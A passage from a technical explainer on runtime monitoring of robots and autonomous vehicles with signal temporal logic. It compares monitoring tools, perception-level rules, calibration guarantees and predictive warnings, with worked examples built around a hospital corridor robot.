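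Infinite output robustness is a warning only when it lasts for a whole run or a whole set of tests. At a single moment it is normal, since most of the time nobody is near the robot. The division into inputs and outputs is a simplification here, because the distance to a person, d, depends partly on how the robot moves. If d counts as an input, the robot is not held responsible for it, even when it could have kept further away. For Formula A, which contains only d, output robustness would always be infinite and would add nothing to the verdict.

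### Locating a fault in a service robot

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested RTAMT on a simulation of Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has one arm, weighs 40 kilograms and has a top speed of 0.22 m/s. They wrote one formula for the whole system and one for each of its three software components: perception, which estimates where the robot and the obstacles are; the planner, which chooses a path; and the controller, which follows it.

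| Monitored part | Formula | Positions used |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | G[0,3](distance to each obstacle > 0.3 m) | true |
| Perception | G[0,7] F[0,5](error in each position < 0.1 m) | perceived and true |
| Planner | G[0,3](distance from path to each obstacle > 0.2 m) | perceived |
| Controller | G[0,7] F[0,5](deviation from path < 0.1) | perceived |

In a normal run, all four margins stayed positive. In the run described earlier, where wrong waypoints sent the robot into a desk, only the planner margin and then the collision margin turned negative.

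The result transfers only partly to a deployed robot, because the collision and perception formulas used true positions from the simulator, and a deployed robot has only its own estimates. Its perception formula could check those estimates only if a second system, such as ceiling cameras, measured the positions independently. Its collision formula would have to use perceived distances, so if perception missed the desk, the planner and collision margins could both stay positive until the impact. The planner fault was the easy case for a deployed robot, because the planner's formula needs no true positions.

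### Exploring an aircraft's elevator control

The same paper uses RTAMT at design time, on a Simulink model of the system that moves an aircraft's elevators. These are the flaps on the horizontal tail that tilt the nose up or down. The model has four hydraulic actuators, two for each elevator, and backup components that can take over after a fault. The actuators must follow the pilot's command pc. For the position lep of the left elevator, the formula is

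G(↑(pc ≥ m) → G[0,T] F[0,t](|pc − lep| ≤ n)).

When the command steps up to m or more, the elevator must be within n of the command at least once in every t seconds, for the next T seconds. The formula allows the elevator to oscillate through the commanded position without settling there. Using F[0,t] G[0,T](|pc − lep| ≤ n) instead would require it to settle.

Yamaguchi and colleagues first varied the height of the steps between 1 and 1.75 and their frequency between 0.2 and 1. They ran 16 simulations, one for each combination, and plotted the margins as a heat map, which shows where the system comes closest to failing. Pass-or-fail results would have shown which simulations failed, but not where other failures might be.

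They then used an optimiser to choose the inputs. It ran a simulation, read the margin, changed the pilot's commands to reduce the margin, and repeated. The margin fell gradually over the iterations. Engineers call this search for a violation *falsification*. It needs a margin because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show whether a change has brought the system closer to a violation. A search that finds no violation doesn't prove that none exists.

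### How fast it runs

RTAMT took about 0.5 ms per sample on a desktop computer in dense-time Python, the slowest mode that Yamaguchi and colleagues measured. At 100 samples per second, a new sample arrives every 10 ms, so monitoring a single formula would use about 5% of the available time.

They report that the C++ back end is roughly ten times faster than Python, but the gap depends on the length of the window. In the 2020 paper, Ničković and Yamaguchi timed a single update of a G formula on a laptop:

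| Window length (time steps) | C++ | Python |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 ms | 0.23 ms |
| 1,000 | 0.2 ms | 0.85 ms |
| 10,000 | 0.8 ms | 29 ms |
| 100,000 | 4.7 ms | 310 ms |
| 1,000,000 | 46 ms | 72 s |

The corridor robot's two-second window spans 40 time steps at 20 samples per second, so compiling the C++ version would help little. Compiling it makes a difference when a rule covers the last few minutes of a signal sampled at a high rate.

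*MSTLO* (Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitoring library written in Rust and an independent comparison with RTAMT that explains why long windows are slow. The paper reports that RTAMT's discrete-time monitor doesn't use the double-ended queue that finds a moving minimum or maximum efficiently. Its time per sample grows in proportion to the window length for G and F, and with the square of the window length for "until". The dense-time monitor does use the queue, but it is written entirely in Python and can't handle "until" in live use.

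On a recent laptop, RTAMT's discrete-time monitor took 3 to 5 microseconds per sample for formulas without "until", and 218 microseconds for an "until" with a 1,000-second window at one sample per second. The dense-time monitor took 38 to 106 microseconds. MSTLO, called from Python, was 10 to 13 times faster than the discrete-time monitor on most formulas and about 50 times faster on the "until". All these times are short enough for the corridor robot, but the difference would matter on a small processor or with hundreds of formulas.

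### SENTIL

SENTIL, the Rust tool from the earlier 100,000-sample timings, is a stronger candidate to replace RTAMT. Quansah and Bonnah got identical margins from the two tools on all five of their discrete-time formulas. This is useful evidence that both are correct, since two separately written programs are unlikely to contain the same mistake.

The size of the speed advantage is less clear. The paper's table shows SENTIL to be 34.6 to 62.7 times faster, which matches the raw times listed there, but the accompanying text gives 14 to 31 times for the same test. The introduction gives 14 to 380 times, and the 380 seems to come from a separate test in dense time. The comparison used RTAMT 0.3.5, which the package-tracking site DepScope dates to April 2023, so it doesn't cover the 2026 release.

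The memory figures are also hard to interpret. Quansah and Bonnah write that RTAMT stores a signal's whole history, so its memory use grows without limit. That applies when RTAMT evaluates a complete recording. Its live discrete-time monitors need only bounded memory, though its dense-time ones have no such bound. In the measurements, RTAMT's extra memory fell from 6.8 MB for the simplest formula to 0.5 MB for the most complex. One would expect it to rise, and the drop probably reflects memory that the program had already reserved.

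In the most convincing test, Quansah and Bonnah ran SENTIL on a Raspberry Pi 4, a computer costing about $55, in the boot of an autonomous car. During two hours and 87 km on the road, it checked 60 formulas 85 times a second, which left 11.76 ms for each round. The average round took 9.57 ms and the slowest 11.09 ms, so the monitor met all 612,000 deadlines. Its memory use stayed at 12.3 MB. The checks took about 81% of the available time on average, which leaves room for only a few more formulas. The monitor reported 23 violations, but Quansah and Bonnah don't say how many an observer would have called dangerous.

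They add that RTAMT would take 47 ms per round on the same hardware and so exceed the deadline "by a factor of 47", but the correct factor is 4. The 47 ms also appears to come from a different test, run in a driving simulator on a server. Their table implies that RTAMT needs less than 0.01 ms per sample for one formula on that server, or about 0.6 ms for 60 formulas. The Pi is much slower, but without a measurement it is unclear whether RTAMT would miss the deadline there.

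SENTIL's main addition is the probability operator. The formula P≥0.99(G[0,10](d ≥ 0.5)) requires that, with a probability of at least 99%, the robot keep its distance for the next ten seconds. SENTIL first fits a model of the sensor's errors to calibration data, in which the true values are known. It then generates many possible signals from the model, computes the margin of each, and counts the share that are positive. To estimate a probability to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of being further off, it needs

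N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

signals. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 18,400. This bound covers only the error from using a finite number of signals. If the model of the sensor is wrong, more signals give a more precise wrong answer.

In the driving simulator, a car at a busy junction was within its permitted 0.3 m of sideways deviation, but SENTIL estimated a 0.94 probability of ten seconds without a collision. The car slowed down, and the probability rose back above 0.99 within 1.8 seconds. Quansah and Bonnah present this as a hazard that ordinary monitoring misses. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the ordinary rules covered only the car's present position and clearance, while the probabilistic one also used predictions of where pedestrians would go.

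### Other tools

RTAMT returns only delayed margins, so an engineer who wants the interval of margins that are still possible needs another tool. MSTLO can compute these intervals, but this takes much longer than computing delayed margins. For a G with a window of 1,000 seconds and an F inside it, Thomsen and colleagues measured 469 microseconds per sample with intervals and 0.29 with delayed margins. MSTLO's "eager" mode, which reports true or false as soon as the verdict is certain but gives no margin, took 0.27. That mode is the better choice for a program that only has to stop a robot or end a simulation early. MSTLO requires a time limit on every temporal operator.

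STLRom, a C++ library that can be used from Python, also computes intervals. Alexandre Donzé wrote both STLRom and Breach, a MATLAB and Simulink toolbox for monitoring, test generation and falsification. Breach suits work like the elevator study. It is less suitable for a robot in service, because its live monitor starts from one fixed moment and reprocesses the whole recording at each new sample.

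Reelay, written in C++ with a Python interface, monitors formulas about the past, with or without margins. An engineer could use it directly for Formula C but would have to rewrite Formula B by hand. R2U2 is for small embedded computers with tight memory and timing limits. Its formulas combine true-or-false conditions, such as whether d ≤ 1.0, over a limited number of time steps, so it gives verdicts instead of margins. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe one part of R2U2 that reports true, false or undecided at every step, and another that gives the final verdict by a known deadline.

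Training a neural network to satisfy a formula requires the margins of thousands of signals at once, along with their gradients, which show how each margin would change with the signal. RTAMT processes signals one at a time on a CPU and computes no gradients. *STLCG++* processes many signals at once on GPUs and computes the gradients too.

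## Monitoring what a neural network sees

So far, the corridor robot's monitor has received the correct distance to the nearest person. On a real robot, a neural network may estimate that distance from camera images. If the network misses someone, the controller keeps the robot moving, and the monitor computes a large safety margin from the same wrong distance. *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) notes that almost all earlier STL monitoring algorithms assumed that sensor readings match the true state exactly.

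### Sensors with a known error limit

Formula A, G(d ≥ 0.5), has a margin of 0.2 m on the example run. If every measurement is within 0.15 m of the true distance, the true margin lies between 0.05 and 0.35 m, so the robot kept the required distance at the sampled moments. If the measurements are accurate only to within 0.25 m, the true margin lies between −0.05 and 0.45 m, so the verdict is undecided.

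For longer formulas, the monitor gives each predicate an interval of possible margins and combines the intervals by the same rules it uses for samples that haven't arrived yet. *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions* (Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) proves that the true margin lies within the resulting interval as long as every true value is within its error limit.

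The intervals can determine a verdict when the margin alone is too small to do so. Formula B has a margin of only 0.05, so the tolerance guarantee covers only errors below 0.05 in both signals. Suppose distances are accurate to 0.15 m and speeds to 0.02 m/s. At t = 2, the implication's value is the larger of d − 1.0, which is between −0.25 and 0.05, and the speed margin, which is between 0.03 and 0.07. The result is between 0.03 and 0.07, and no other moment lowers it. The robot therefore satisfied Formula B, even though the distance errors can be three times the margin.

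Baird and colleagues tried the method on recordings of a small indoor blimp, with position errors of up to 0.02 m and velocity errors of up to 0.075 m/s. Each time step took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 3.5, about as long as monitoring two signals would take. A formula's thresholds can also be intervals, which helps when an engineer knows a braking distance only approximately. In a simulated control problem, the computed interval was as narrow as possible at 107 of 119 time steps.

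Intervals can also replace missing samples. *Online Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties for Imprecise Signals* (2021) points out that interpolation gives only an approximate margin, while an interval gives definite bounds. For example, suppose the distance can change by at most 2 m/s and the scanner reports 20 times a second. If one scan is lost between two exact readings of 0.8 m, the distance at the time of that scan must have been between 0.7 and 0.9 m.

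An error limit doesn't help when the network fails to detect a person. If someone is 0.4 m away and the network reports only the next person, 3 m away, the error is 2.6 m. An interval wide enough to include such errors would leave almost every verdict undecided.

### Rules for the detector's output

A detector's output can reveal a fault even when nobody knows the objects' true positions. People don't vanish from the middle of an image or turn into bicycles, so an engineer can write requirements that forbid such changes in the detector's output.

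STL is awkward for perception data because its formulas refer to a fixed set of signals. An object detector returns a varying number of objects in each frame, each with a class such as "pedestrian", a confidence between 0 and 1, and a bounding box marking its place in the image. A tracker then tries to keep each object's identifier the same across frames. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) presents spatio-temporal perception logic (STPL) for such data. STPL adds "for every object" (∀) and "there is an object" (∃) to temporal logic. Its formulas can also compare objects in different frames and compute how much their boxes overlap.

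One requirement is that a perception system must classify a new object within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. The motivating example is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Several sensors had detected her, but the perception software did not settle on one class for her and so could not predict her path. In a few frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, a detector violated the same requirement by relabeling a cyclist as a pedestrian within 0.08 seconds.

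Another requirement is that if a confidently detected object disappears anywhere but near the edges of the image, another object must be hiding it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked KITTI's labels for hidden objects against this rule and found inconsistencies in 17 of 21 recordings. Such inconsistencies matter for the calibration methods below, which all rely on labelled data.

Their tool works on recordings. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, present a monitor that checks similar rules live. For each frame, one of its rules is

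∀x((confidence(x) > 0.8 ∧ x is away from the edges) → x was in the previous frame with confidence > 0.7).

The rule catches cases where a detector loses a person and then finds them again. In a driving simulator, checking it took 7 microseconds per frame with two objects and 540 microseconds with ten, which is fast enough for an ordinary camera. Balakrishnan and colleagues report these running times but not how many detector failures the monitor caught.

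Their second rule requires the box of each object x to overlap by at least 30% with its box in the previous frame. As printed, the formula is satisfied if the previous frame contains some object y for which "if y is x, then the boxes overlap" is true. Any object other than x makes that implication true, so x can jump across the image without violating the formula as long as something else was in the previous frame. Replacing "if y is x, then" with "y is x, and" fixes this, but a newly arrived object then violates the formula.

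Rules of this kind also depend on the tracker. In the KITTI frames, some objects exchanged identifiers, which kept the condition of one rule about where objects may reappear from coming true, so the rule passed vacuously. A rule can also be violated when the detector is correct. For example, someone who steps out from behind a laundry trolley appears suddenly in the middle of the image, which PerceMon's first rule treats as a fault.

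The most serious gap is that a rule stated "for every object" checks only the objects the detector reports, so it holds when the detector reports none. A detector that misses the same person in every frame is consistent and breaks none of these rules.

### Comparing images with examples

Kapoor and colleagues describe Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL), which uses a pretrained network, the encoder, instead of an object detector. The encoder turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar scenes. The engineer describes a situation by supplying reference images of it.

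Let Z be the set of embeddings of the reference images, z the embedding of the current image, and dist a measure of the distance between two embeddings. In the basic form of an ETL predicate, the monitor computes the distance to the nearest reference,

δ(z) = min dist(z, z_g), over all z_g in Z,

and the predicate is true if δ(z) ≤ ε, where ε is a threshold. Its margin is ε − δ(z). The usual operators then combine predicates into formulas.

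In one example, the reference images show a robot gripper that isn't holding anything, and ε is 0.409. In four consecutive frames, δ is 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the margins (ε − δ) are 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.018. The formula G(not holding) therefore fails at the fourth frame, in which the gripper has grasped an object. The margins have no physical unit, so an engineer can't tell from them how far the gripper was from the object.

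Kapoor and colleagues set ε in two ways, both using recordings with known true labels. The first maximises the F1 score, which balances precision (the share of detections that are correct) against recall (the share of true cases that the predicate detects). The second finds the largest δ in each calibration run among the frames where the situation is present. Conformal prediction then sets ε so that it is at least as large as the corresponding maximum in a new run with a chosen probability, here 90%.

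The second method guarantees that, in at least 90% of new runs, the predicate detects every moment when the situation is present, provided the new runs resemble the calibration runs. This guarantee does not limit false detections, so a predicate that is always true would satisfy it.

The first test used a simulated car that had to reach a goal and avoid an obstacle:

| Predicate | Threshold | Precision | Recall |
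|---|---|---|---|
| At the goal | best F1 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| At the goal | conformal | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Near the obstacle | best F1 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Near the obstacle | conformal | 0.70 | 0.92 |

As intended, the conformal threshold raised recall for the goal in exchange for some precision. But recall fell slightly for the obstacle, where a missed detection is more dangerous. These figures are calculated per frame, while the guarantee applies to whole runs, so they don't test the guarantee directly.

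On simulated robot-arm tasks, ETL's mean F1 score was 0.817, compared with 0.790 for the better of two other embedding-based monitors. Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether ETL could recognise the phases of a task, such as moving an object and then putting it down, in five recordings of real robot arms from the DROID dataset. Its mean F1 score was 0.813, compared with 0.390 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. ETL got the order of the phases right in four recordings and Qwen2-VL-2B in two.

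The comparison's setup favours ETL, because ETL's encoder came from a model trained on DROID, while Qwen2-VL-2B is a general-purpose model from 2024 with about 2 billion parameters, far weaker than the best models of 2026. Qwen2-VL-2B still scored higher on the task with the most phases, 0.585 to 0.531.

In a further test on 15 DROID recordings, the monitor could not reliably identify a release, because an open gripper looks much the same before it grasps an object as after it has released one. The "release" predicate was true in nearly every frame, with a recall of 1.000, a precision of 0.162 and an agreement with the true labels of 0.163. The monitor still confirmed the order "hold, then release" in every recording, but this is weak evidence, since a predicate that is almost always true will also be true after any grasp.

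The corridor robot would face a similar difficulty. An engineer could collect images of people 0.5 m away, but clothing and lighting also change an image's embedding, perhaps more than moving a person from 0.5 m to 0.6 m away does.

### Why a predicate's guarantee does not cover a formula

A guarantee about recall limits only missed detections, and the formula determines whether those are the dangerous errors. High recall suits G ¬near_obstacle because the monitor then rarely fails to report that the car is near the obstacle. For F at_goal, a predicate with high recall but low precision can make the monitor report success before the car has arrived. Formula B needs protection against both missed detections and false positives, because the monitor must not miss a nearby person or wrongly conclude that the robot is slow.

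Guarantees also weaken when a formula combines several predicates. If two predicates are each reliable in 90% of runs, they may fail in different runs, so both are guaranteed to be reliable in only 80% of runs.

The same problem arises over time when a guarantee applies only to a single moment. Suppose the estimated distance is within 0.15 m of the truth with 95% probability at any given moment. Formula A depends on all seven samples of the example run. If the errors are independent, the probability that all seven are within the limit is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. Without assuming independence, the guaranteed probability is only 1 − 7 × 0.05 = 65%. At 20 samples per second, this lower bound falls to zero after one second.

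The remedy is to calibrate on whole runs. In *pacSTL*, Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) did this for the predicted motion of a drone and a ship, but the reasoning also applies to estimates from a camera. For each moment of a simulated drone flight, they computed a region that should contain the drone's state, such as its position and speed, and tested the regions on 1,500 new flights. The bound on the probability that the state left its region was between 5.3% and 8.5% for single moments and 9.1% for any time during the flight. Only the 9.1% bound applies to a formula about the whole flight. The monitor finds the smallest and largest margin that each predicate can have in each region, then combines these intervals in the usual way.

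The bound for the whole flight is only slightly higher because failures tend to occur in the same flights. If failures were independent, a 5.3% chance at each of 20 moments would affect about two thirds of flights. Calibrating on whole runs accounts for this clustering, which adding up the probabilities for single moments cannot do.

### One network for changing formulas

Calibrating for a whole formula has a drawback: when the formula changes, the calibration no longer applies. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, train one network whose outputs can serve many formulas about the past. They compare two designs, both with seven predicates:

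- The *rolling* monitor estimates the current margin of each predicate from the latest images. It stores these seven numbers at every step and computes the operators H and O from the stored values.
- The *semantic-basis* monitor estimates the margins of H and O directly, for windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. With seven predicates, two operators and five windows, that is 70 numbers.

A formula then needs only "and" and "or". For example, Formula C without its outer G becomes O[0,2](d > 1.0) ∨ v ≤ 0.2. At t = 4 in the example run, the two parts have margins of −0.1 and 0.05. Suppose the network estimates both correctly, but calibration shows that its estimates can be up to 0.03 too high. The monitor subtracts 0.03 from each, which gives −0.13 and 0.02, and takes the larger. The formula's margin is at least 0.02, so the monitor can certify that the robot meets the rule. If the lower bound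 were negative, the monitor would report "uncertain".

This works for every such formula because a minimum or maximum of valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound. To make all the bounds hold at once, Hoxha and colleagues calibrate on the largest overestimate among all the numbers, after scaling them to be comparable. A single 90% guarantee then covers every combination of "and" and "or", so there are no separate error probabilities to add up.

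The supervisor could also change the distance limit without retraining, since raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 m lowers the margin of O[0,2](d > 1.0) by 0.5. The rolling monitor can use any window length up to 16 steps, but the semantic-basis monitor has to learn each one.

The calibration can give a weaker guarantee, which holds at one randomly chosen moment of a new run, or a stronger one, which holds at every moment of the run. The table shows how much each monitor had to subtract from its estimates for the rule "the space in front has been clear throughout the window", in a simulation of a robot at a pedestrian crossing. The baseline calibrates each predicate at each moment separately and adds up the error probabilities.

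| Window (steps) | Guarantee | Semantic basis | Rolling | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | random moment | 0.33 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| 4 | random moment | 0.39 | 0.38 | 3.76 |
| 16 | random moment | 0.56 | 2.25 | 6.68 |
| 16 | every moment | 5.61 | 6.67 | – |

The rolling monitor does best with the shortest window because it has fewer numbers to learn. With long windows, it has to allow for the worst error among many stored estimates. Both monitors certify far fewer moments under the stronger guarantee. With a 16-step window, the semantic-basis monitor certified 87.4% of moments under the weaker guarantee and 36.5% under the stronger one, although the robot was following the rule at nearly every moment.

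These corrections come from a separate calculation for each formula, using stored calibration errors. The calculation is quick and needs no new data, but it covers only that formula. Covering all formulas at once would generally require larger corrections.

Hoxha and colleagues also tested the monitors on driving data from the self-driving car company Waymo. For one safety rule, the semantic-basis monitor certified 85.0% of moments as safe, and 98.5% of those certifications were correct. But it also certified 31.9% of the moments when the car was breaking the rule. The guarantee allows this because it averages over all moments, and the car broke the rule at only about 4% of them. Under the stronger guarantee, the monitor made no false certifications but certified only 52.0% of moments.

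The Waymo test doesn't show how the monitors perform when a pedestrian is missed. The images were small bird's-eye drawings made from the recorded positions of road users, so they already included everyone Waymo's sensors and software had detected.

### Errors shared by the monitor and the controller

*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) sorts perception monitors by whether they use the perception system's input, its output or its internal activations. If the camera doesn't capture a person, a monitor can't detect that person from any of these sources. A monitor based on embeddings can correct some of an object detector's mistakes, but if both use the same camera, a dark corridor or a dirty lens affects both. If the monitor also uses the controller's encoder, it can't distinguish two scenes that the encoder maps to the same embedding. A calibration guarantee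 doesn't help when the lens is dirty, because those runs no longer resemble the calibration runs.

A second sensor that works differently can help. Suppose a camera system misses 1% of people and a laser scanner also misses 1%. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person only once in 10,000 cases. If the same people are hard for both to detect, both can miss a person as often as once in 100 cases. The benefit depends on how often the sensors fail together, which an engineer has to measure.

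Lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, and cameras sometimes fail at different moments. Hekmatnejad and colleagues show a driving scene in which a car is visible to the camera but no laser points fall on it, so it is missing from the lidar data until the next frame. Their rule that an approaching car must also have been in the previous frame detects the miss only after the car appears in the lidar data. Comparing the lidar data with the camera image could have revealed the miss immediately.

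The corridor robot can make such a comparison with an ordinary STL formula. If the camera's distances are accurate to 0.15 m and the scanner's to 0.05 m, two correct measurements of the same person differ by at most 0.2 m:

G(|d_camera − d_laser| ≤ 0.2)

If a person stands 0.4 m away and the camera system reports 3 m, the monitor raises an alarm because of the 2.6 m difference. The formula doesn't show which sensor is wrong. Until the faulty sensor is identified, the monitor can use the smaller distance for Formula A, which is cautious but causes more false alarms.

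A third sensor can help locate the fault. If the scanner and an ultrasonic sensor agree with each other but not with the camera, the camera is probably at fault. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) extends this reasoning to whole perception systems. It organises the diagnostic information in a graph and gives algorithms that use it to detect and locate faults.

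Separate sensors aren't enough if their data pass through the same software. In the Tempe crash, the sensors detected the pedestrian, but the classification software failed. A monitor that took its data from that software would have received the same faulty classification. The corridor robot's monitor should therefore read the laser scanner directly. For Formula A, it can use the distance to the nearest object that isn't on the robot's map, whether or not that object is a person. The monitor would then also raise an alarm for an abandoned trolley, but it would no longer depend on a neural network to recognise people.

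## Warning before the requirement is broken

In the example run, the interval monitor can't predict whether the robot will slow down in time, because it allows for every speed in the assumed range even while the robot is braking. A monitor can warn earlier if it uses a model of how the robot moves, or recordings of earlier runs, to better predict what comes next.

### What the robot can still do

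Model predictive monitoring uses equations that give the system's next state for each possible control. Yu, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Model Predictive Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, write the model as xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), where xₖ is the state at step k and uₖ is the control. Their monitor puts the run so far into one of two classes:

- **Feasible:** at least one permitted sequence of controls leads to a complete run that satisfies the formula.
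- **Violated:** no permitted sequence does, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

Suppose someone stands still directly in the corridor robot's path. The robot takes one sample per second, and its brakes can reduce its speed by at most 0.2 m/s in each second. The state consists of the distance d and the speed v, and until the robot stops, the model is

dₖ₊₁ = dₖ − vₖ and vₖ₊₁ = vₖ − uₖ, with uₖ between 0 and 0.2.

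The requirement is G[0,10](d ≥ 0.5), which is Formula A with a limit of ten seconds. A program works backwards from the end. With one second left, the robot will cover v metres whatever it does, so d must be at least 0.5 + v. With two seconds left, it will cover v metres in the first second and at least v − 0.2 in the second. The table gives the smallest distance from which the robot can still comply:

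| Speed now | 1 s left | 2 s left | 3 s or more left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 0.7 m | 0.7 m | 0.7 m |
| 0.4 m/s | 0.9 m | 1.1 m | 1.1 m |
| 0.6 m/s | 1.1 m | 1.5 m | 1.7 m |

A robot that is 1.6 m away and moving at 0.6 m/s, with at least three seconds left, can no longer avoid a breach. Even with full braking, its distance falls to 1.0 m, then 0.6 m, then 0.4 m over the next three seconds. The monitor can raise the alarm three seconds before the breach, when the current margin for Formula A is still 1.1 m.

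The states from which the robot can still comply form the *feasible set*. A program computes feasible sets before the robot goes into use, and the live monitor only looks up the current state in them. Yu and colleagues prefer this to searching for suitable controls during operation, which can take too long for nonlinear systems and requires the monitor to store the whole run so far. If the formula has parts that the robot must complete, such as F[0,10](at the charger), the monitor also records which parts are done and uses the feasible set for the remaining parts.

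These methods cover only some formulas. *Online Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2022) handles only formulas whose time windows do not overlap. Their later method removed this limit, but neither method accepts one temporal operator inside another. *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic* (Han, Li and Yin, 2025) added nesting, which rules such as G[0,7] F[0,5](error < 0.1) need, but its grammar still allows "or" to join only conditions without temporal operators. Formula B doesn't fit as written, because its implication joins a distance condition to an F.

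Han and colleagues prove that, if the model is exact, their monitor raises every alarm it should and no false ones. That condition matters in the example run, where the robot starts 1.6 m from a person at 0.6 m/s. This state counts as violated in the table, yet the robot never comes closer than 0.7 m. The distance falls by 0.3 m in the first second, not 0.6 m, so the person is not standing still directly ahead. A more cautious model might allow for the person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s. Almost every state would then count as violated, because no braking can keep the robot 0.5 m away from someone who walks into it.

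A correct "violated" alarm means that none of the permitted controls can still satisfy the requirement. The alarm can still be useful if the engineer leaves an available control out of the model. For example, if the model includes only normal braking, the alarm marks the last moment for an emergency brake. Otherwise, the monitor should warn while the state is still inside the feasible set but close to its edge.

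A separate check can show when the model no longer fits. Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026), in *Predictive Varanus*, monitor the order of events instead of distances and speeds, using a model that engineers wrote during design. Their example is a rover that inspects a nuclear store and must return to the entrance if it measures high radiation. After a high reading, every continuation the model allows ends in an aborted mission, so the monitor reports, before the rover aborts, that the mission can no longer be completed. If the rover drives on to another inspection point instead, the monitor gives the verdict "reject", which means that the rover's behaviour no longer matches the model and the model's predictions no longer apply. A similar check on the corridor robot would have flagged the unexpected 0.3 m.

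### Subtracting an error bound from a forecast

When nobody can write a model of how people move, a neural network can learn to forecast the rest of a run from its beginning. The monitor computes the formula's margin on the forecast, but a positive margin means little if the forecast could be badly wrong. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) uses conformal prediction to calculate how much to subtract from the margin to allow for forecast error.

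Suppose the corridor robot makes a forecast whenever it first detects a person within 2 m, and the requirement is G[0,5](d ≥ 0.5) from that moment. The engineers train the network on one set of recorded encounters and set aside 19 others for calibration. For each of the 19 they compute a score:

R = predicted margin − actual margin.

A positive score means that the forecast was too optimistic. With K calibration runs and an allowed failure rate δ, the error bound C is the p-th smallest score, where

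p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For K = 19 and δ = 0.1, p is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the two largest scores are 0.18 m and 0.26 m, the 18th smallest is 0.18 m. When the robot meets someone new and the forecast margin is 0.30 m, the lower bound on the actual margin is 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12 m. The bound is positive, so the monitor gives no warning. With a forecast of 0.15 m, the bound would be −0.03 m and the monitor would warn.

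The reasoning needs no assumption about the network or the shape of the error distribution. If the new encounter comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The chance that it is one of the 18 smallest, and so no larger than C, is at least 18 in 20. For δ = 0.1, at least nine calibration runs are needed, because with eight, p would be 9 and there would be no ninth score.

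### What the 90% refers to

The guarantee is

P(actual margin ≥ predicted margin − C) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability covers the random choice of both the new run and the calibration runs. Lindemann and colleagues point out that it is an average over calibration sets, so the set an engineer happens to collect may do worse. With only 19 runs this matters. If no two scores can be equal, about 8% of such sets give a bound that holds in fewer than 80% of new runs. Larger sets vary less.

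The probability is also an average over all encounters, just as the translators' guarantees were averages over all instructions. If children are rare, the bound could fail for most of them and still hold in 90% of encounters. The 90% is a share of all encounters, including those with a warning, so if the monitor gives no warning in only 400 of 1,000 encounters, the robot may on average break the rule in up to 100 of those 400.

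The guarantee covers one forecast, made at a fixed point in each run. If the robot repeats the forecast during an encounter, the engineers have to calibrate on the largest error in each run, as they do for perception errors over time.

### Tests on an aircraft and a car

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method in two simulators, with an allowed failure rate of 5%. In one, an F-16 started from random conditions and manoeuvred to avoid hitting the ground. The network, trained on 1,520 flights, forecast the altitude for the next two seconds. In the other, a car drove round a long left turn under one of two neural-network controllers, with random disturbances to its steering and speed commands. One controller had learned by imitating examples, and the other had learned a safety condition, called a control barrier function, from expert driving. They used 700 training runs for each controller.

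The car had two requirements. After the first ten seconds, its distance from the lane centre had to stay at or below 2.25. If the distance reached 1.25, a five-second period at or below 1.25 had to begin within five seconds. Each test used 100 new runs:

| System and requirement | Calibration runs | Runs where the bound held | No warning, but requirement broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16: altitude at least 750 m | 5,680 | 96 | 0 |
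| Car, imitation: stay in lane | 200 | 95 | 1 |
| Car, barrier function: stay in lane | 200 | 95 | 0 |
| Car, imitation: return to centre | 200 | 98 | 1 |
| Car, barrier function: return to centre | 200 | 92 | 2 |

The results fit the promised 95%. Even the 92 is not surprising, since with a true rate of 95%, about one in eight tests of 100 runs would have 92 or fewer successes. The last column is weaker evidence for the method, because a monitor that warned in every run would score zero throughout.

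The table shows the *direct* method, which calibrates on the margin of the whole formula. When the formula changes, the engineer has to recompute the scores but not retrain the network. But a warning doesn't show which part of the formula is at risk. The *indirect* method bounds the error in the predicted state at every future step and then computes the worst margin within those bounds, so an engineer can see which condition may fail and when.

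The indirect method needs far more data because it divides the allowed failure rate among the steps. For the F-16's 200 steps, each step gets 0.05/200 = 0.00025, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. Even with 5,680 runs, the bound at each step was the largest error seen in calibration. Lindemann and colleagues did not try the method on the car, for which they had only 200 calibration runs.

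### When the robot or its surroundings change

The rank argument fails if the new run comes from a different source than the calibration runs. For example, an engineer may update the controller so that the robot drives faster, or the hospital may move it from an office corridor to a children's ward. Forecast errors may then be larger, and the old scores don't show by how much. The monitor can also cause such a change. If the robot brakes after each warning, its runs no longer resemble those recorded without a monitor.

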